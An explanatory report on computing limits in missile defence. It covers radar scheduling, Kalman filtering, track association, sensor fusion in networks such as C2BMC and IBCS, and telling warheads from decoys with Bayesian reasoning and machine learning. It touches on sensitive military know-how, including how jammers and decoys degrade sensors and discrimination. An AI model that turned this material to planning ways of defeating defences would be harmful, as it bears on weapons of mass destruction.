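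When the computer is overloaded, more and more jobs become overdue. A rule that always picks the most overdue job would spread the delay across everything, including the objects that matter most. Designers therefore have to specify the order in which the software drops work. Known debris can wait longest, and the search for new objects can slow down, but a warhead that an interceptor is approaching must be measured on time. *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation* reports that Bell's engineers modelled both track priorities and the response to overload in their simulation of Safeguard.

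Slowing the search may cause the radar to miss the next wave of an attack. An attacker can also overload the radar on purpose. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes jammers that copy a radar's pulses and send back many false echoes. The echoes take little power to transmit, and processing them can significantly delay the radar.

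### Machine learning in simulated radars

Machine learning could replace a hand-written scheduling rule with one learned by trial and error. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a neural network divided each 2.5-second cycle between searching for targets and tracking up to five of them. Training penalised the network for inaccurate tracks, undetected targets and exceeding its time budget. It learned to spend more time on distant targets and to search more when there was little to track.

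With the network, the radar began tracking a new target after 6 seconds on average, compared with 20.33 seconds with a conventional optimiser, which recalculated the best division of tracking time in every cycle. Each decision took the network 1.9 milliseconds and the optimiser 5.4 milliseconds.

The comparison favoured the network, however, because the optimiser had to spend a fixed share of time searching whenever it had targets to track, while the network could vary that share. Both tracked targets about equally accurately, so much of the network's advantage may have come from flexible scheduling, which older rules can also provide. The simulated targets moved at no more than 2 metres per second, about a brisk walking pace, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would handle missiles.

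*Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ewers, Cormack and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fighter aircraft's radar in three dimensions. The best network reduced average track uncertainty by about a third compared with a plain line-by-line scan, but results varied so much between runs that the ranges for the two methods overlapped heavily. The plain scan was still better at searching.

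In both studies, the programmers chose how much a missed target should matter relative to a poor track. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2025) instead proposes computing a range of best compromises, from which someone still has to choose. In each of them, neither searching nor tracking can improve without making the other worse.

Machine learning can improve less on older detection methods when the noise is simple and the pulse shape is known, because the matched filter is already the best way to bring out the echo. It is more promising against rain, ground echoes and jamming, which no simple formula describes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 600 papers and found that conventional methods were weakest at classifying targets. The papers came from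 academic databases, so the survey is much better evidence of what researchers have tried than of what radars in service use.

### Testing a software-driven radar

New software can improve a radar after delivery. In Army Times' *Army to make new missile defense radars after year of troubleshooting* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, the Army's program executive officer for missiles and space, argues that a software-driven digital radar can keep pace with changing threats. The Army plans to build 94 of these radars, at an estimated cost of $13 billion over the programme's life.

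Some of the improvement over the current Patriot radar comes from better hardware. LTAMDS uses gallium nitride, a semiconductor that gives more power and wastes less than the older gallium arsenide, and the new radar has more than twice the performance of the current one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon to continue building gallium nitride (GaN) LTAMDS missile-defense radar*.

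The Army tested three prototypes between July and December 2024, with less encouraging results. DOT&E judged the radar "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and move. Faster signal processing would not solve most of these problems.

The testers also could not determine how well the radar works against ballistic missiles. It had taken part in a missile flight test, but they needed a simulation to assess its performance more widely, and DOT&E did not accept the simulation as valid for that purpose. The Army nevertheless planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam between October and December 2026, almost two years before its decision on full-rate production.

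### Infrared satellites and processing in orbit

An infrared satellite only receives, so it has no pulses to schedule, but it still needs a threshold for what counts as a detection. A sensor with 4 million detectors that takes ten images a second produces 40 million readings a second, and even a one-in-a-million error rate would give 40 false alarms a second. The software therefore also has to check whether a bright spot persists from one image to the next and moves like a missile.

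The satellite can process its images on board or send them to the ground for this work. If each detector reading takes 12 bits, the sensor in this example produces 480 million bits a second, while a hundred track messages a second, at 1,000 bits each, take only 100,000. Processing in orbit therefore reduces the load on the radio link. It can also save time, because a satellite that is out of sight of a ground station can pass a short message to another satellite instead of waiting or relaying every image.

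The disadvantage of on-board processing is that the satellite may discard the rest of the image. When images are processed on the ground, engineers can go back to the stored images after a missed launch, lower the threshold and try a new program. With on-board processing, they can do this only if the satellite has kept the data or sent it down. The on-board computer must also run on little power and withstand radiation, and nobody can go up to replace it.

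The US Space Development Agency is building satellites that depend on laser links to pass tracks between them. *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program* reports auditors' findings that the agency went ahead with later purchases before proving that these links worked as intended. Commercial satellite bodies and their flight software also needed a lot of unplanned work, which contributed to delays. GAO made six recommendations, including that the agency assess new critical technologies and discuss with military users which capabilities it was postponing. The Pentagon accepted five in full and one in part. Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026) reports that the agency disputed the details of many of the findings.

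Plans for computing in orbit now go beyond a processor on each satellite. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces the orbital data centres of Golden Dome, the planned American shield, back to Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era scheme for small interceptors in orbit. Such a centre could combine data from many satellites before sending anything to the ground. This would especially help infrared sensors, because a single satellite measures only a missile's direction, and calculating the missile's distance requires a second viewpoint.

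## How do many detections become one picture, and what does that cost in computing?

One detection gives a rough position at one moment. To aim an interceptor or predict an impact point, the computer has to combine many detections of the same object into a track and exclude detections of other objects.

### Predict, compare, correct

Most tracking software uses some form of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter stores an estimate of the object's position and of how large the error is likely to be. For each new measurement, it predicts where the object should be, compares that prediction with the measurement, and corrects the estimate.

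Suppose a warhead is flying straight towards a radar at 7 km per second. The computer estimates that it is 700 km away, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 80 metres. The predicted distance a second later is 693 km. This prediction is less certain than the old estimate because the speed is also uncertain, which we can suppose adds 60 metres of error. The squares of independent errors add, so the prediction has a typical error of √(80² + 60²) = 100 metres.

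The radar now measures 693.1 km, which is 100 metres farther than predicted, and its own typical error is 50 metres. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. That fraction, the gain, is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the prediction's error and R is the square of the measurement's. Here K = 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8, so the estimate moves by 80 of the 100 metres, to 693.08 km. The square of the new error is (1 − K)P = 2,000, and the typical error is therefore about 45 metres. The result is better than either the prediction or the measurement alone.

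If the same figures apply every second, the error soon settles at about 41 metres, where each prediction adds as much uncertainty as each measurement removes. Running the same calculation on a faster computer would not lower the error. A radar with a typical error of 25 metres would lower it to about 23 metres.

A real filter also estimates velocity and works in three dimensions, so it needs at least six numbers and a six-by-six table of their uncertainties. Multiplying two such tables takes 216 multiplications, and an update involves several of these products. The filter's accuracy also depends on how it models motion. If it models an object as coasting and the object turns, it will give too much weight to its predictions, and its estimates will lag behind the object. Designers can set it to allow for larger changes in motion, but then it smooths out less of the radar's error.

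### Which detection belongs to which track?

The example assumed that the measurement came from the warhead. Deciding which measurement belongs to which track is called data association, and the filter helps with it. In the example, prediction and measurement should typically differ by √12,500, or about 112 metres. The computer can ignore any detection more than about three times that distance from the predicted position, a limit engineers call a gate. Among debris, though, several detections may fall inside one gate, and a single detection may fall inside the gates of several tracks.

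Ten detections can be paired with ten tracks in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. For twenty of each, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need 77 years.

Matching the closest track and detection first is quick but can produce a much worse overall match. Each possible pair gets a penalty that rises with the gap between the detection and the track's prediction. Suppose track A has a penalty of 10 with detection 1 and 20 with detection 2, while track B has a penalty of 15 with detection 1 and 100 with detection 2. A with 1 has the lowest penalty, but choosing it leaves B with 2, for a total of 110. Matching A with 2 and B with 1 gives a total of only 35.

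Assignment algorithms find the pairing with the lowest total cost without trying every combination. One of the best known, the Hungarian method, relies on each track taking exactly one detection. Subtracting the same amount from all of one track's costs therefore changes every total equally and leaves the best pairing the same. Subtracting 10 from A's costs leaves 0 and 10, and subtracting 15 from B's leaves 0 and 85. Detection 1 now has the lowest cost for both tracks. The same kind of subtraction works for detections, and taking 10 off both costs of detection 2 leaves A with 0 and 0, and B with 0 and 75. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 now gives a total of 0, the lowest possible. Larger tables need more rounds, but in good versions the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of tracks, from about a thousand basic steps for ten tracks to 8,000 for twenty.

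In practice, a radar misses some objects and reports others that do not exist. The software therefore adds entries for "no detection this time" and "new object or false alarm", each with its own cost.

Even the best pairing at one moment may be wrong. When two objects pass close to each other, the next few measurements often show which was which, but by then the computer may have mixed up their tracks. Multiple-hypothesis tracking carries several possible pairings forward instead of committing to one too early. If each look leaves two plausible choices, there are 1,024 possible histories after 10 looks and more than a million after 20, which takes one second at 20 looks a second.

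No computer can keep up for long if the number of histories keeps doubling, so the software drops unlikely histories and merges those that have become nearly identical. If it keeps the hundred most likely, it may have to make up to a hundred times as many updates, although in practice many histories share most of their tracks. It may also drop the correct history. Postponing a choice takes time too, and a terminal defence with 30 seconds in total has very little to spare.

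### From 18 MIPS to 18,000

In 1980 Davis and Couch estimated that updating one track took about 3,000 instructions. With 300 targets and 20 updates a second, the load is

3,000 × 300 × 20 = 18 million instructions per second

or 18 MIPS. This covers only the tracking. Searching, discrimination and guiding interceptors come on top, and the computer of the Site Defense programme managed just over 19 MIPS.

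Because the three numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the load. The table shows the load when the numbers are changed one at a time and then all together, and compares it with the 128,000 MIPS of a 2025 desktop processor.

| Change | Load | Share of a 2025 desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 MIPS | 0.014% |
| 10 updates a second | 9 MIPS | 0.007% |
| 3,000 targets | 180 MIPS | 0.14% |
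| 30,000 instructions per update | 180 MIPS | 0.14% |
| 30,000 targets | 1,800 MIPS | 1.4% |
| Ten times as much of all three | 18,000 MIPS | 14% |

The row with 30,000 targets is fairly plausible, because re-entry can break up what one missile carries into thousands of objects, according to Davis and Couch. The system also records some of these objects more than once, so the computer has to recognise and delete the duplicates.

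The computing needed for association grows faster with the number of objects than the computing needed for tracking. If a sensor reports 300 objects at once and the software solves the whole assignment together, it takes 300³, or 27 million, steps. At 20 looks a second, that is 540 million steps a second. With 3,000 objects it is 540 billion a second, more than the desktop processor can do. But the gates usually split the problem into smaller ones, because an object in one part of the sky cannot be confused with one 100 km away. If 3,000 objects fall into 300 separate groups of ten, the work drops to about 6 million steps a second. Aiming a narrow radar beam at one predicted position reduces the work further, because few other objects are in the beam. The problem is hardest in a dense cloud where nearly all the objects are close together, and a good algorithm helps far more there than a processor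 twice as fast.

### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one picture. It is useful because sensors of different types or in different places have different weaknesses. A radar might measure distance to within 30 metres, but an error of 0.06 degrees in direction puts an object 1,000 km away about a kilometre to one side. A second radar viewing the object at a right angle to the first can correct that error with its own accurate distance measurement.

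In the 1970s, Safeguard's short-range radar was already combining its own data with tracks from the long-range radar. *Data Processing System*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories history, describes the data links between sites and the precision clock at each one.

The radars' clocks must agree closely because the targets are so fast. If two clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, the radars will place a warhead moving at 7 km per second at points 70 metres apart. Misalignment causes larger errors, since a radar whose north reference is off by a tenth of a degree misplaces an object 1,000 km away by about 1.7 km. Averaging more measurements does not remove these errors, because they are the same every time. The network has to find them by comparing different radars' measurements of a known object, such as a satellite, and then subtract them. *A Design Scheme for Collaborative System of Netted Radar*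 (2024) proposes synchronising a group of radars with signals from China's Beidou navigation satellites.

Errors like these can produce duplicate tracks. If two radars report positions 1.7 km apart for the same warhead, each with a stated accuracy of 100 metres, the software will track two warheads, and the defence may fire at both. Loosening the test for a match reduces this risk but makes the software more likely to merge two real warheads into one track, leaving one of them without an interceptor.

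Measurements also arrive late, and a warhead covers 14 km in two seconds. If the message includes the accurate time of the measurement, the computer can predict the object's current position. This works well for an object coasting through space and much less well for one that is manoeuvring. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in a Chinese paper on fusing tracks from several radars, point out that radars also take measurements at different intervals. Their method converts the separate estimates to a common time before combining them. When an old measurement arrives after a newer one, the computer may have to redo the later updates.

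The most deceptive error is counting one measurement twice, because it makes the track look more accurate without adding any information. Two independent estimates, each with a typical error of 100 metres, combine into one with an error of 71 metres. Suppose radar A sends its track to command post B, which passes it on to C, and C also gets it directly from A. If C treats the two copies as independent, it will calculate an error of 71 metres when the true figure is still 100. With ten copies, it would calculate 32 metres.

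This false confidence lowers the gain, so the filter gives too little weight to new measurements. It also shrinks the gate, so the computer may reject the object's next detection and start a duplicate track. One remedy is to label every measurement with its origin and discard repeats, but this is difficult once many measurements have been blended into a track. Another is to use a cautious method, such as covariance intersection, that never reports more accuracy than the estimates would justify if they overlapped completely. In this example, it would leave the error at 100 metres even if the two estimates were independent and combining them could have reduced it.

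### How much should each radar send?

In a 2024 paper from the China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, Liu, Lü and colleagues distinguish four stages at which a network can share data: radar signals, features extracted from them, single detections, and finished tracks. Sharing at an earlier stage preserves more information. For example, two radars may each receive an echo from the same object that is too weak to cross the detection threshold, while their combined signals would cross it. If the radars share only tracks, neither will detect the object.

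Combining signals across a radar network requires far more communications capacity than combining tracks. A receiver that takes 10 million samples a second, each stored as two 16-bit numbers, produces 320 million bits a second, more than 3,000 times as much data as a hundred short track messages a second. Combining signals also requires much tighter synchronisation. Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Engineering Design and Implementation of Radar Network Cooperative Detection System*, name aligning time, frequency and position as the main problem for such networks.

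Processing data at each radar before sending it can save bandwidth. *Data Compression and Network Design for Signal Fusion based Distributed Radar* (2024) describes a method in which each radar discards weak signals that are probably noise, then sends a coarser version of the rest. In a simulation with four radars, this cut the traffic to a thousandth and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 0.7 decibels, or about 15 per cent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated radars on moving platforms, which usually have to rely on radio links. With coarse data, the radars detected targets nearly as well as with 16-bit data, using less than 20 per cent of the bandwidth. Both results come from simulations, which can assume perfect clocks and alignment, but they show that a cheap processor at each radar can partly make up for a slow link.

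### C2BMC: connecting is easier than fusing

The main American network for missile defence is C2BMC, short for Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications. Its first workstation began operating in 2004, and by 2016 there were more than 70, according to CSIS's *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)*. Commanders use it to plan defences, follow a battle and manage sensors. In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also listed managing tracks and controlling forward-based radars as uses of the network.

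The silo-based interceptors that protect the United States long relied on the best single source among several radars, according to a Defence Online report on a $157 million upgrade contract. The upgrade was to correlate and fuse data from satellites and from radars on land and ships into one composite picture. Choosing the best source is a sensible way to avoid duplicates and double counting, but it discards the other radars' measurements.

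A network can be valuable even without full fusion. An upgrade in 2019 allowed Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system, to engage a missile using only tracks from remote sensors, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin enhances C2BMC system* (2019). The ship can then launch its interceptor before the missile comes within range of the ship's own radar. But any error in the network's clocks or alignment causes an error in the interceptor's aim until the interceptor's own sensor finds the target.

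In the 2025 financial year, testers checked whether the Long Range Discrimination Radar could track a missile's warhead and the objects around it, and report them to C2BMC. DOT&E lists this among the American system's demonstrated abilities but leaves further detail to a classified report. The result is good evidence that a new sensor can feed the network, but it doesn't show how accurate the combined picture is or how often one object appears in it twice.

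### IBCS: any radar, any launcher

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) works on a smaller scale and is more directly involved in firing interceptors. A Patriot battery traditionally relies on its own radar, so if the radar fails or a hill blocks its view, the launchers are of little use. IBCS connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers, smaller Sentinel air-surveillance radars and the operations centres through a shared fire control network, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. A launcher can then fire at a target tracked by a radar somewhere else.

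Such a track has to be more accurate than one on a commander's map of a whole region. An error of a few kilometres hardly matters there, but it can put a target outside an interceptor's field of view.

In 2022, soldiers operated IBCS for ten months in its initial operational test at White Sands in New Mexico. They intercepted several kinds of target, including a fast tactical ballistic missile, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman IBCS air and missile defence system complete key test phase*. In another flight test there in October 2025, crews intercepted two stand-ins for cruise missiles, with US Navy participants connected to the network, according to Northrop Grumman's *Integrated Battle Command System Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test* (2025).

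Both accounts rest on announcements by Northrop Grumman, which builds IBCS. Still, an interceptor is unlikely to hit its target if the track is poor, so the tests are strong evidence that the network can deliver data good enough for an intercept. They are much weaker evidence about association in a large attack, because two targets can be paired with two tracks in only two ways.

### The Chinese platform and its thousand missiles

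In autumn 2025 news outlets around the world reported that China had a working prototype of a global missile defence system that could track a thousand missiles at once. The source was a paper published on 2 September in the Chinese journal *Modern Radar* by a team under Li Xudong, an engineer at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, quotes several passages from the paper.

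The thousand in those passages refers to data processing tasks, not missiles. The team wrote that the prototype could schedule "up to 1,000 data processing tasks across nodes". A task in such a system could be converting a file, matching two tracks or publishing a warning. Following one missile may take many tasks, and one task may handle many missiles, so the figure cannot be converted into a number of missiles. The newspaper nevertheless attributes the claim about a thousand missiles to the developers, and Asia Times attributes it to the paper.

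Tracking a thousand missiles would take little computing power. By the 1980 estimate, it takes 3,000 × 1,000 × 20 = 60 million instructions a second, less than a thousandth of what a desktop processor can do. Detecting a thousand missiles and getting the data to one place in time would be much harder.

The team says it built software that collects finished products (tracks, images, launch alerts, threat warnings and identification results) from existing warning systems. The software converts them to common formats and makes them available centrally, without requiring the older systems to be rebuilt. It uses QUIC, an internet protocol that web browsers also use, to send data over congested or unreliable links. The team tested the prototype across several nodes of the warning network, and the newspaper reports that the Chinese military has deployed it.

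The platform is plausible and useful, and does much the same job that C2BMC has done since 2004. Because it gathers tracks and warnings that other systems have already processed, it also has to deal with duplicates and double counting. The quoted passages give no figures for accuracy, delay or how many real missiles it followed in a test. Its claimed planet-wide coverage depends on the satellites and radars that feed it, since software cannot extend their view. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times calls the platform a "brain and nervous system". It is an early warning network that could support missile defence, but it does not include interceptors.

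### What limits the picture today

Processors stopped being the main limit on ordinary tracking long ago. They still matter where a network combines raw signals or keeps many hypotheses about which detection belongs to which object in a dense cloud, and on satellites, where electrical power is scarce.

Communications are a tighter limit. The Star quotes Dan Knight of the defence company Arcfield as saying that the data needed for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, already exist but are "just not in the right places". That is probably true of many older radars, which different manufacturers built for different services, but it is less convincing for new threats. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly lower than ballistic missiles and can turn, so a defence has to follow them continuously, and from several directions if it relies on infrared satellites. SmallSat News (2026), summarising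 a GAO audit, reports that in January 2026 the US Space Development Agency and its partners had still not fully demonstrated that their satellites could deliver timely three-dimensional tracks to the ground. Such a track needs good measurements from at least two satellites, accurate knowledge of where each one was pointing, and a link that works at the right moment.

Once the links work, the quality of the measurements limits how accurate the combined picture can be. A radar beam half a degree wide covers almost 9 km at a distance of 1,000 km. If two objects in the beam are at the same distance and moving at the same speed, their echoes merge and the radar reports a single detection. The association software then has one measurement for two objects, and further computing cannot reliably recover the second.

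## Can more computing tell a warhead from a decoy?

Even perfect tracks would give only the position and velocity of each object. The defence must still work out which one carries the warhead, even when the attacker sends no decoys. Kitzman noted in *Parametric Multispectral Infrared Bulk Filtering for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (2001) that a solid-fuel motor alone can leave many pieces of hot debris near the warhead. The warhead is about a metre long, and according to the American Physical Society it can look much like discarded missile parts to both radar and infrared sensors.

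### Weight shows only in air

Warheads are heavy, and a missile can carry many decoys only if they are light. This is the most reliable difference between them, but the defence cannot use it for most of the flight. Air slows an object by

a = ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, A its frontal area, m its mass, and C a number that depends on its shape. In space ρ is practically zero, so the mass makes no difference.

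Mass starts to matter on re-entry. A balloon with the same size and shape as the warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows down 100 times as quickly. If the thin upper air takes 1 metre per second off the warhead's speed in one second, it takes 100 off the balloon's, and the balloon ends that second about 50 metres behind. A radar can easily measure this gap, but by then little time is left to act on it.

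### Comparing objects with models

In midcourse the computer has to rely on weaker clues, called features. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses two kinds of radar data. The first is the strength of the echo over time, which rises and falls as an object turns. The second is a profile of the reflecting points along the line of sight, which gives a rough idea of the object's length and structure. An infrared sensor can add brightness and temperature.

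To identify an object from a sensor's measurements, a computer needs something to compare them with. Silberman's *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* therefore starts by modelling how each type of object will appear to the sensor. The warhead model gives the probability of each possible measurement if the object is a warhead, and the decoy model does the same for decoys.

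Researchers have studied motion extensively as a way to identify warheads. A spinning warhead wobbles slightly and regularly, like a top, while debris usually tumbles. If the warhead's tip circles the axis of the wobble three times a second at a distance of 10 cm, it moves at about 1.9 metres per second. At a radar wavelength of 3 cm, this motion shifts the frequency of the tip's echo up and down by as much as 126 hertz. A radar pointed straight along the axis would detect no shift, because the tip would move neither towards it nor away from it.

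### One warhead among ten objects

Suppose one of ten objects is a warhead, and a test flags 90 per cent of warheads and 10 per cent of decoys. Before the test, each object has a probability of 10 per cent of being the warhead. Bayes' rule gives the probability for an object that the test has flagged:

P(warhead | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The test correctly identifies 90% of warheads and 90% of decoys. With one warhead and nine decoys, it flags an average of 0.9 warheads and 0.9 decoys as warheads, so a flagged object is equally likely to be either.

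The same rule is easier to use with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result for a warhead divided by its probability for a decoy, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

1:9 × 9 = 1:1

If another, independent test of the same quality also flags the object, the odds become 9:1, or 90 per cent. The results for the other objects also help. If exactly one of the ten objects is known to be a warhead and the first test flags only one, that object has a 90 per cent probability of being the warhead even without a second test. If the first test flags two, each has a probability of about 48 per cent.

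The defence can still make two errors. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, call them leakage, which means not shooting at a warhead, and false alarms, which here means shooting at decoys. With two independent tests, the rule for firing determines how many of each the defence makes:

| Fire at an object if | Warheads not shot at | Average number of objects shot at |
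|---|---|---|
| both tests flag it | 19% | 0.9 |
| the only test flags it | 10% | 1.8 |
| at least one of two tests flags it | 1% | 2.7 |
| no test used, fire at everything | 0% | 10 |

The case in the last row would use many interceptors. The United States has 44 in its Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the country against intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire four or five at each object that it cannot rule out. A single missile that released ten such objects would take 40 to 50 interceptors and could use up the whole stock.

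Firing several interceptors at one object makes a hit more likely, but this does not help if the object is a decoy. The interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the misses are independent, four interceptors have a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit. If the object is as likely to be a decoy as a warhead, the chance of destroying a warhead is only 48 per cent. *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) therefore includes both the probability of classifying a warhead correctly and the probability that an interceptor destroys it.

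### When two objects give the same measurements

If one of ten objects is a warhead and the other nine are decoys that produce every measurement with the same probability as the warhead, the likelihood ratio is 1. Each object's odds of being the warhead therefore stay at 1:9, a probability of 10 per cent, however many times the computer updates them. A faster computer would reach that answer sooner, but a better program could not improve on it, because the measurements contain no information that distinguishes the warhead from the decoys.

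Repeated measurements can tell apart objects that differ only slightly. Suppose a warhead is 5 degrees warmer than a decoy and each measurement has a typical error of 10 degrees. A single measurement reveals very little, but the average of 100 independent measurements has a typical error of only 1 degree, so the difference is clear. The extra information comes from the sensor, which has to keep the objects in view long enough to collect it. If there is no difference between the objects, averaging more measurements doesn't help.

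An attacker can push the ratio towards 1 without copying the warhead perfectly. The American Physical Society points out that the attacker could make the objects differ from one another and also change the warhead's appearance. The defence would then see many differences but not know which of them identified the warhead. In terms of Bayes' rule, its model of the warhead would have to allow for so many appearances that hardly any measurement would be evidence for or against an object being the warhead.

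The size of the sensor also limits the information available. An interceptor's final stage, the kill vehicle, finds its target with an infrared telescope. According to Wright, the telescope in the current American design has an opening of 20 cm. The finest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the opening. For infrared light of 10 micrometres, that is one part in 20,000, so an object a metre long looks like a point until it is about 20 km away. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, that leaves about two seconds before impact. This fits the American Physical Society's account, in which the objects appear as points about a minute before impact and show any shape only in the last few seconds.

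### What faster computers do solve

Processing is the limit when the sensor has delivered the information but the computer cannot extract it in time. Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006) worked on such a case in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*. They wanted to combine a ground radar's tracks with the interceptor's using Bayesian networks, which are models of how uncertain facts depend on one another. A full network might have taken too long to run during an engagement, so they tried running several small ones in parallel.

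Splitting a large network into smaller ones can save a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and in the worst case a program has to consider them all. Four separate groups of five have only 32 combinations each, or 128 in total. But the small networks ignore any connections between facts in different groups. A computer fast enough to run the full network can take those connections into account.

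Fast processing also helps during re-entry, when the computer has only seconds to measure how quickly thousands of fragments are slowing down. This slowing in the air provides new information, and the computer's speed partly determines whether the defence can use it.

Some processing can make radar data easier to compare but cannot add detail that the radar did not measure. A wobbling object produces a smaller frequency shift when the radar views it from closer to the axis. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*, tried to correct for this by stretching the images that show the shift, which put the patterns on the same scale. This raised a neural network's accuracy from about 89 to 92 per cent with one type of image and lowered it by about three percentage points with another.

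### Machine learning without real warheads

Machine learning can find useful features without an engineer having to choose them, but it needs thousands of labelled examples, and adversaries don't make their warheads available for measurement. The public studies on warheads by Lee and by Wei therefore both used simulated radar echoes.

Lee's team, which included engineers from the South Korean company Hanwha Systems and the country's Agency for Defense Development, simulated six shapes, including cones, a cylinder and plates. Their networks distinguished regularly wobbling targets from tumbling debris with over 99.82 per cent accuracy. But the team randomly split one collection of simulated images, using 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent for the final test, so the networks were tested on the same six objects they had trained on. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of motion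 leave different traces, but it gives little indication of how the networks would classify an unfamiliar object.

The studies also disagree about how decoys move. Lee and colleagues assume that decoys tumble or wobble loosely because they are light, while Wei and colleagues assume that they wobble regularly, as warheads do, but through a wider angle. A network that had learned to classify any object that wobbles regularly as a warhead would probably misclassify many of Wei's decoys.

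Some high scores also come from real measurements, but of objects that are much easier to classify. *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects Based on Deep Learning* (2024) reports an accuracy of up to 100 per cent for spinning objects measured with a laser on a laboratory bench. Its simulations used a cube, a cone and an ellipsoid.

A better test is to train a network on simulations and then give it real objects. Researchers can do this with MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, taken from an aircraft. A team from the company Scalian and the French defence ministry simulated these vehicles using ordinary 3D models from the internet (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*). Networks trained on these simulations identified 86 per cent of the real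 images correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

Computing power made this study possible. One graphics processor produced 21,600 training images in under ten minutes, and 30 versions of each, with different ground surfaces, in less than four hours. Training on all of them raised the accuracy to 87 per cent. Without this variety in the training images, differences in the ground alone could lower the accuracy by more than 4 per cent. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, reached almost 88 per cent by mixing images from two simulators, hoping that the errors of one would partly offset those of the other.

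Accuracy can fall much further when the real object differs from the simulated one, a problem known as dataset shift. Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95 per cent on another public collection, whose makers had carefully matched each simulation to the actual vehicle. Camus and colleagues report that the figure dropped to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test. Other teams also came close to 95 per cent by using real images to make their simulated ones more realistic, but this method failed for types of vehicle that were missing from the real images, as an enemy's new warhead would be.

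Decoys are designed to be mistaken for warheads, whereas the trucks in MSTAR were not designed to look like tanks on radar. Calatrava and colleagues found similar weaknesses in programs that learn to recognise false radar echoes. These programs need a lot of training data and can become too closely fitted to the simulation that supplied it.

### The dispute over midcourse defence

When the physicists first published their conclusion that the American system had not proved itself against realistic threats, the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, rejected it, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office gave the agency some support in 2024, when it found that the system, with all its planned sensors and control systems, had shown it could defend the country against a small number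 of missiles with simple countermeasures.

The agency has also kept improving discrimination. By 2019 it had delivered software with better cueing from a large sea-based radar and updated threat databases, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. It has since added the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, and its next interceptor will carry several kill vehicles. The extra kill vehicles will let the defence attack more of the objects it is unsure about, although they will not be any better at telling a warhead from a decoy.

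The technical case for more sensors is sound, because a decoy that resembles a warhead on one radar may look different on an infrared sensor, or on a radar at another wavelength or angle. If three independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of only 3, their combined ratio is 27, which raises the odds that an object is a warhead from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. Combining such clues requires better algorithms, which are worth having whenever the decoys are imperfect.

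The American Physical Society doubts that the present system can collect enough of these clues. The current kill vehicle can receive little data from other sensors after leaving its booster, although the new interceptor will probably improve this. The radar at sea has a very narrow field of view, and the one in Alaska uses a longer wavelength, which shows less detail. In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended several short-wavelength radars that would work with infrared sensors to watch the objects for long periods. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead.

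Flight tests cannot settle whether more computing can tell a warhead from a decoy, because as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. When engineers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports that decoys that were hard to distinguish in early tests did not appear in later ones. These tests show that an interceptor can hit the right object when the likelihood ratio is very large, but not whether it can do so when the ratio is close to 1.

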